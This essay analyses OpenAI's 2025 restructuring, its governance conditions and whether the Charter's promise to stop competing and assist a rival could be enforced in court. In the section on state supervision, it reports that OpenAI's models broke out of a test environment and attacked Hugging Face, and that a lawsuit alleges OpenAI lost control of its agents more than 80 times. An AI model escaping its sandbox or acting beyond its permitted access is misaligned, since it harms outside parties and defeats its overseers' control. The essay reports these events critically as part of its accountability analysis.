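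His defence is hard to prove because the same person may hear about a risky model in the morning as a director of the PBC and in the afternoon as a director of the nonprofit, and nobody can easily tell which interest decided the vote. California's answer was annual training on the two sets of duties for directors who serve on both boards, provided by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain asked that the safety committee keep records, written at the time, of how it reached each important decision. Those would be more useful than training because judges and regulators can read them.

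The group also said that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the PBC, their appointment powers would mainly protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025, shortly after Musk's bid, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The board tried to do so once, when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and its failure supports Weissman's point. But Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The conditions also required a second director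 who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano now holds that seat and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, will strengthen the safety committee's work.

Another condition required a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides whether a relationship does so. Obsolete counted four of the eight directors at the closing who might fail a stricter test. Altman is an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its success. If none of the four counted as independent, the board would not have an independent majority. The attorneys general accepted the board's own view of which directors were independent.

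Critics also said that nobody outside the negotiations could tell how much power the safety committee has. Its authority comes from the September 2024 board resolution and the contract with the PBC, neither of which is public. Under the memorandum, the committee's approval right must match "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders don't know what that practice was. The memorandum also leaves "safety and security" undefined. If the phrase covers only the testing and release of models, the PBC's directors can weigh profit against the mission when deciding on military contracts or how fast to race competitors.

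Bonta's office knows more than the public because OpenAI has to give it the contract and any important amendment, and notify it before making a material change to the committee's authority. The secrecy therefore matters less for enforcement, though the public still depends on the state. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", and that its value would depend on who its members were and how active they were.

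Under the memorandum, only the nonprofit's power to appoint directors is exclusive, although Obsolete's early account listed "sole authority to appoint and remove directors" among the conditions. Under Article V of the certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors would use such a power against directors who cared too much about the mission.

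That is unlikely for now. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares at the closing, so if the threshold is two-thirds of all shares and the nonprofit opposed a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour. Investors could not reach that figure without Microsoft, which held roughly 27%. They also could not choose the replacement. The other shareholders own 74% of the equity but don't appoint directors, so Fortune mistook equity for control when it wrote that the nonprofit had given up 74% of its control. The nonprofit's protection will weaken as OpenAI issues more shares. Not For Private Gain estimated that its stake might have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised money in March 2026, in which case a removal would need about 86% of the other shares.

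The nonprofit's warrant pays out if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when its safety committee may need to choose caution. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions. The nonprofit is supposed to prevent such a race, but the warrant gives it a financial interest in OpenAI winning one.

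The terms also had defenders. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons' office, praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a PBC was "a clear and durable vehicle" for a company with goals beyond profit.

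Obsolete made a more basic objection, that the law should have allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI showed that it would advance the mission better than the old structure did. In the memorandum, Bonta relied on the conditions and on the deal being financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit, and did not state that the restructuring would advance the mission. He may have believed that it would, or that the conditions were worth more than an uncertain lawsuit, but this is not clear from the memorandum.

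Some of the largest losses were safeguards that OpenAI had never promised in the Charter. OpenAI removed the old limits on investors' profits, so the nonprofit lost its claim to everything above them. Microsoft's rights had excluded AGI, but it now keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. Keeping the Charter could not protect either safeguard, because OpenAI had put them in its agreements with investors and Microsoft.

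## Whether the promise to stop competing could be enforced today

The stop-and-assist clause comes closer than anything else in the Charter to a rule a judge could apply. OpenAI would also lose more by keeping this promise than by keeping any other in the document.

### What OpenAI promised

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and nears AGI "before we do". It makes this promise because it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI says it will settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

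OpenAI does not say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned. If OpenAI decides, it could find that no rival qualifies. The signatories of the April 2025 letter wanted the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether it considered any other leading lab value-aligned, and OpenAI has not answered publicly.

The words "before we do" may also release OpenAI from the promise. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that expects to build AGI first can say that no other project has come close before it. The clause is also hard to apply without one clear leader, such as when three or four labs are about equally close.

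The two-year example is not a fixed threshold either, since OpenAI said only that it "might" be a typical condition. OpenAI also did not say whose estimate of the odds would count, or how anyone would test whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI by outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI was more precise about AGI when money depended on it. Willison traced the terms under which Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Profit is a crude measure of intelligence, but a court could have applied that test. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft that appear to have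 ended the arrangement.

The two actions that OpenAI promised are just as open to interpretation. "Stop competing" could mean closing ChatGPT, or only ending the training of more capable models. "Assisting" could mean the merger that OpenAI described in 2019, or lending computing power, or sharing safety research. The parties would have to agree on what both terms mean while one of them gave up a very large business. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the two companies abandoned a much smaller deal, to probe each other's models, after it had reached the contract stage.

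Courts do not usually enforce an agreement to settle the important terms later, though they sometimes enforce a duty to negotiate. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2013), the Supreme Court of Delaware held a drug company to its express promise to negotiate a licence in good faith. A California appeal court recognised a similar duty in *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), but limited compensation to what the plaintiff had lost by relying on the promise. In both cases the parties had dealt directly with each other. A rival with a signed contract containing the clause could therefore probably make OpenAI negotiate, or pay for refusing to, but a court would be unlikely to write the terms of the assistance.

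### A rival that meets the condition

Suppose that in March 2027 a panel of respected forecasters gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 30% chance. The rival lets outside evaluators test its models and has delayed releases when they found problems. It asks OpenAI to stop training competing models and to lend it safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it does not consider the rival value-aligned, and releases a more capable model of its own.

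| Who could act | Legal basis | What they must prove | Likely remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | Promissory estoppel | It reasonably relied on the clause and lost by doing so | Money for the loss | OpenAI promised the rival nothing directly |
| A donor | Charitable trust | The donor gave money on terms that included the clause | An order covering that gift | The gift pays for very little of what OpenAI does |
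| An employee | Promissory estoppel or fraud | The employee took the job because of the clause and is worse off | Lost pay | The release that OpenAI had departing staff sign |
| A shareholder | The duties of a PBC's directors | The directors had a conflict of interest, or no sensible board would have decided as they did | An order to the directors | Most investors want OpenAI to compete |
| The nonprofit's board | Its power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors | Nothing in court | A new PBC board | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board |
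| California's attorney general | The California memorandum, charity law and unfair competition law | The PBC is not using the Charter's principles, or the nonprofit's directors are neglecting the mission | An order to the nonprofit to use its powers; penalties against the PBC | OpenAI's view that the rival does not qualify |
| Delaware's attorney general | The Delaware statement and the duties of the nonprofit's directors | The directors are neglecting the mission, or OpenAI broke a condition | An order to the directors | The discretion that the law gives directors |

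The rival has one of the weakest claims, although its grievance is the most obvious. Its claim would be strongest if it had acted on the clause, for example by telling OpenAI how close it was to AGI because it expected help, and OpenAI had then used the information to catch up. Even then, a court would compensate the rival for its loss but probably not order OpenAI to stop competing. The rival would also have to prove how close it was to AGI, which would mean giving OpenAI's lawyers evidence about its most valuable research.

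A plaintiff would have to defend the 60% estimate to show that OpenAI broke the clause. Judges use expert witnesses to rule on forecasts, for example when they value a company from its expected earnings. But experts disagree far more about AGI than about next year's sales, and OpenAI would find some who put the probability below half. OpenAI's internal forecasts would be better evidence. If its researchers had told the board that the rival would probably reach AGI first, OpenAI could hardly dismiss the outside panel's estimate. A plaintiff could demand such documents before trial, as Musk did when he obtained Brockman's journal.

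OpenAI's refusal to call the rival value-aligned would be harder to challenge in court. When a contract leaves a judgement to one side, courts normally ask only whether that side made it honestly, and a judge might treat this clause the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks to "prioritize safety" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). OpenAI would have trouble arguing six months later that either lab was careless about safety, but it could still argue that the lab was not "value-aligned", which is a vaguer term.

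Shareholders might sue to enforce the promise, but the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) decides how to weigh the interests it must consider, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains. Delaware law protects that decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that no person of sound judgement would approve. If the board did stop competing, shareholders could instead sue the directors for ignoring their interests. Before October 2025, investors had agreed in writing that OpenAI might stop competing. No such agreement with the PBC has been made public, so keeping the promise now carries a legal risk that it did not carry before.

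The directors' best defence would be the clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that lets them consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". It is uncertain whether the clause covers a decision to leave a race. OpenAI put the stop-and-assist clause under the Charter's "Long-term safety" heading and justified it on the ground that a race could leave too little time for precautions, which is good evidence that OpenAI regards the decision as one about safety. A judge might instead limit the certificate's phrase to overseeing "model development and deployment", which is how the resolution that set up the Safety and Security Committee describes the committee's work. But the agreement with the states gives the committee's decisions as an example of safety and security issues, not as a full list.

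If the wider reading is right, it also constrains a board that keeps competing. The directors could not justify the March 2027 release by its revenue, but would have to explain why competing served the mission better than helping the rival.

The nonprofit's board could act fastest because it does not need a court or proof that a rival has met any condition. It could remove the PBC's directors if it thought that competing harmed the mission. A majority would be six of its 11 votes. Only Kolter and Christiano are not also voting members of the PBC's board, so at least four of those six votes would have to come from people opposing a decision they had probably helped to make. The Safety and Security Committee could also halt the new model's release, but only for a reason connected with safety and security.

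If the board did nothing, an attorney general would do better to sue over the mission than over the clause. The state could argue that the nonprofit's directors have a duty to see that AGI benefits everyone, that they allowed a dangerous race, and that OpenAI itself said in 2018 that racing in these circumstances would be wrong. Not For Private Gain made a similar argument in November 2025, that the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete. The state would not have to show that the odds had passed 50%, since the clause would only be evidence of what the mission means. OpenAI would cite the Charter's statement that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The directors would probably win if they had considered the question seriously and written down their reasons, but they would be much more likely to lose if they had never discussed it.

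### Competition law

Antitrust law could make the promise difficult for OpenAI to keep even if it wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement under which one competitor leaves the market to another is among the clearest violations.

Safety is a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. OpenAI would be making much the same argument, that competition is dangerous.

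A lawsuit filed in September 2026, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, gives some idea of the risk. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. They treat an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer and Altman's public response as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's written statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the risk.

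The alleged pact differs from the stop-and-assist clause because all four companies would keep competing, but at a slower pace. But the plaintiffs' method would work at least as well against the clause. Since 2018, OpenAI's website has included an offer to stop competing, and a rival that accepted it would create the agreement.

OpenAI could reduce the antitrust risk by acting alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a company that decides independently to stop training larger models does not violate it. Sharing safety research would also be much easier to defend than dividing up a market. Competition authorities would review a merger and might block one between two leading AI labs.

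This helps OpenAI in court if it does not want to keep the promise. Judges will not order a company to carry out an illegal agreement, so anyone trying to enforce the clause would have to ask for steps OpenAI could lawfully take. An attorney general could ask a court to make OpenAI pause a training run or publish safety work, but would struggle to get an order requiring a deal with the rival.

### The principles of April 2026

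Nobody has shown that a rival has met the condition, so no one has had reason to enforce the clause. The closest thing to a test was on 26 April 2026, when Altman published five new principles that omitted the clause.

The Charter stayed online with the clause unchanged. OpenAI opens the page by stating that the Charter describes "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". The California memorandum has nearly the same wording, with "the PBC will use" in place of "we use". Another OpenAI page, however, presents Altman's five principles as the ones that guide the company's work.

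OpenAI is not known to have said which governs if they conflict. Its June public policy agenda names only the five. If OpenAI has given up the clause, it has not kept Altman's promise to be open about changes of principle. Otherwise it had no change to explain, though it could have said in one sentence that the clause still applies.

OpenAI has kept its agreement to publish the Charter, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge whether the PBC is also using the Charter's principles. The promise to stop competing applies only when a rival pulls ahead, and until then it looks the same whether or not the company intends to keep it. The best evidence of that intention would be preparation. A company that took the clause seriously would probably have someone following its rivals' progress, a view on which of them might qualify, and legal advice on what help it could give. Not For Private Gain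 asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. It asked again in September 2026 and noted that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regards the commitment.

The new principles also give OpenAI an argument against the clause. Altman writes that power over AI can either be held by a few companies or spread among many people, and that OpenAI will resist its consolidation. If OpenAI stopped competing and assisted a rival, there would be one leading project instead of two. In the March 2027 example, OpenAI could say that joining the rival would put too much power in one place. It could also cite the 2018 Charter, which commits it to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI evidently thought a race was the greater danger in 2018, but the five principles suggest that Altman now worries more about concentration.

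OpenAI's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year fits the newer view. Desmarais recounts that Anthropic refused in February to give the U.S. government unrestricted military use of its models, and that the government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 28 February, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War, taking business that Anthropic had given up on principle. The deal did not breach the clause, because nobody had established that Anthropic was close to AGI or ahead of OpenAI.

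### Supervision since October 2025

The attorneys general could ask OpenAI about the clause at the regular meetings it agreed to hold with them. They may have done so, but neither the states nor OpenAI has disclosed how often they meet or what they discuss.

California has acted on other matters. In July 2026 its attorney general's office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). The office did not tell Aguilar and Bracy what it was investigating. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

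That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. He sued on 15 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the meetings had not given Bonta's office a full picture of the incidents, and there is little reason to think it would get a full answer about the clause through informal requests.

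The attack also raised a question about the October 2025 conditions. Not For Private Gain reported that on 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and the group marked OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with that condition. It could not tell whether the Safety and Security Committee had known of the earlier warning signs, and it found no indication that the nonprofit had its own staff to help the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". His description leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop a release, which is one of the few ways it could act on the stop-and-assist clause.

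Bonta chose to sue under laws that apply to any business. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as being about deceptive safety claims. Unfair competition law reaches the PBC directly, allows civil penalties, and lets the state avoid arguing over what "safety and security" means in the memorandum.

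The state could apply the same law to the Charter. If OpenAI's leaders had privately decided never to stop competing, leaving the clause online could mislead the public. The state would not have to prove that anybody had relied on the clause, whereas Musk's false advertising claim failed for lack of reliance. It would still need evidence of the private decision, which makes the case harder than one about whether OpenAI was monitoring its models as it had said.

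OpenAI cannot easily correct a misleading clause in the Charter by deleting it, as a company usually could, because the nonprofit has promised California that the PBC will publish the Charter. OpenAI would have to stand by the clause or openly drop it, and openly dropping it would give the state good evidence that the PBC was not using the Charter's principles.

Jennings is not known to have taken any public step against OpenAI since the recapitalization. In October 2025 she said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain. Other officials have acted on different subjects. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Ten attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),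 which regulates American stock markets, about Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Its publishers had written to Bonta in May to complain that the overlapping boards lacked safeguards for independent oversight.

OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director about six weeks early. Christiano attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear its discussions without owing its shareholders a director's duties. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he was there when it published the Charter. He also still works at a U.S. government centre that evaluates AI models, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in model evaluations or in matters concerning OpenAI.

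The PBC's first annual report on the mission is the other item due. The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI is not known to have published a report by early December 2026. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the year, or longer. A late report would be a small breach that a letter from Bonta could fix. The report's content matters more, because it is the obvious place for OpenAI to say whether it still stands by the clause, though the condition doesn't require OpenAI to address that.

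### The share offering

OpenAI may have to be more specific when it sells shares to the public. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that in September the company ruled out going ahead that year, citing concerns about AI safety. The draft filing is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions the Charter or the states' conditions. Under SEC practice, OpenAI would have to publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

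EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Aguilar and Bracy argue that many buyers will not realise that a charity controls the company. A promise to stop competing would surprise them more. Companies and their directors can be liable to investors for leaving an important fact out of a prospectus, and a real commitment to give up the main business if a rival gets ahead would plainly be important.

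If OpenAI's lawyers then warned buyers that the PBC might stop competing, as OpenAI warned its investors in 2019, they would give the attorneys general a formal statement that the clause still applies. If they told buyers that the Charter does not bind the PBC, they would give the states reason to ask how that fits with the California memorandum. The most likely option is a vague statement, for example that the mission may lead the company to act against shareholders' financial interests. That would probably satisfy the SEC without revealing what OpenAI would do in March 2027.

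Listing the PBC's shares on a national exchange would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over its public benefit. They currently need 2% of the shares, which would cost billions of dollars. For listed companies, Delaware requires 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A foundation or a few wealthy former employees could afford that, and unlike most investors, they might want OpenAI to keep its promise. But unless OpenAI first wrote the clause into the PBC's certificate, they would still be suing over how the directors balanced competing interests, with the Charter as evidence.
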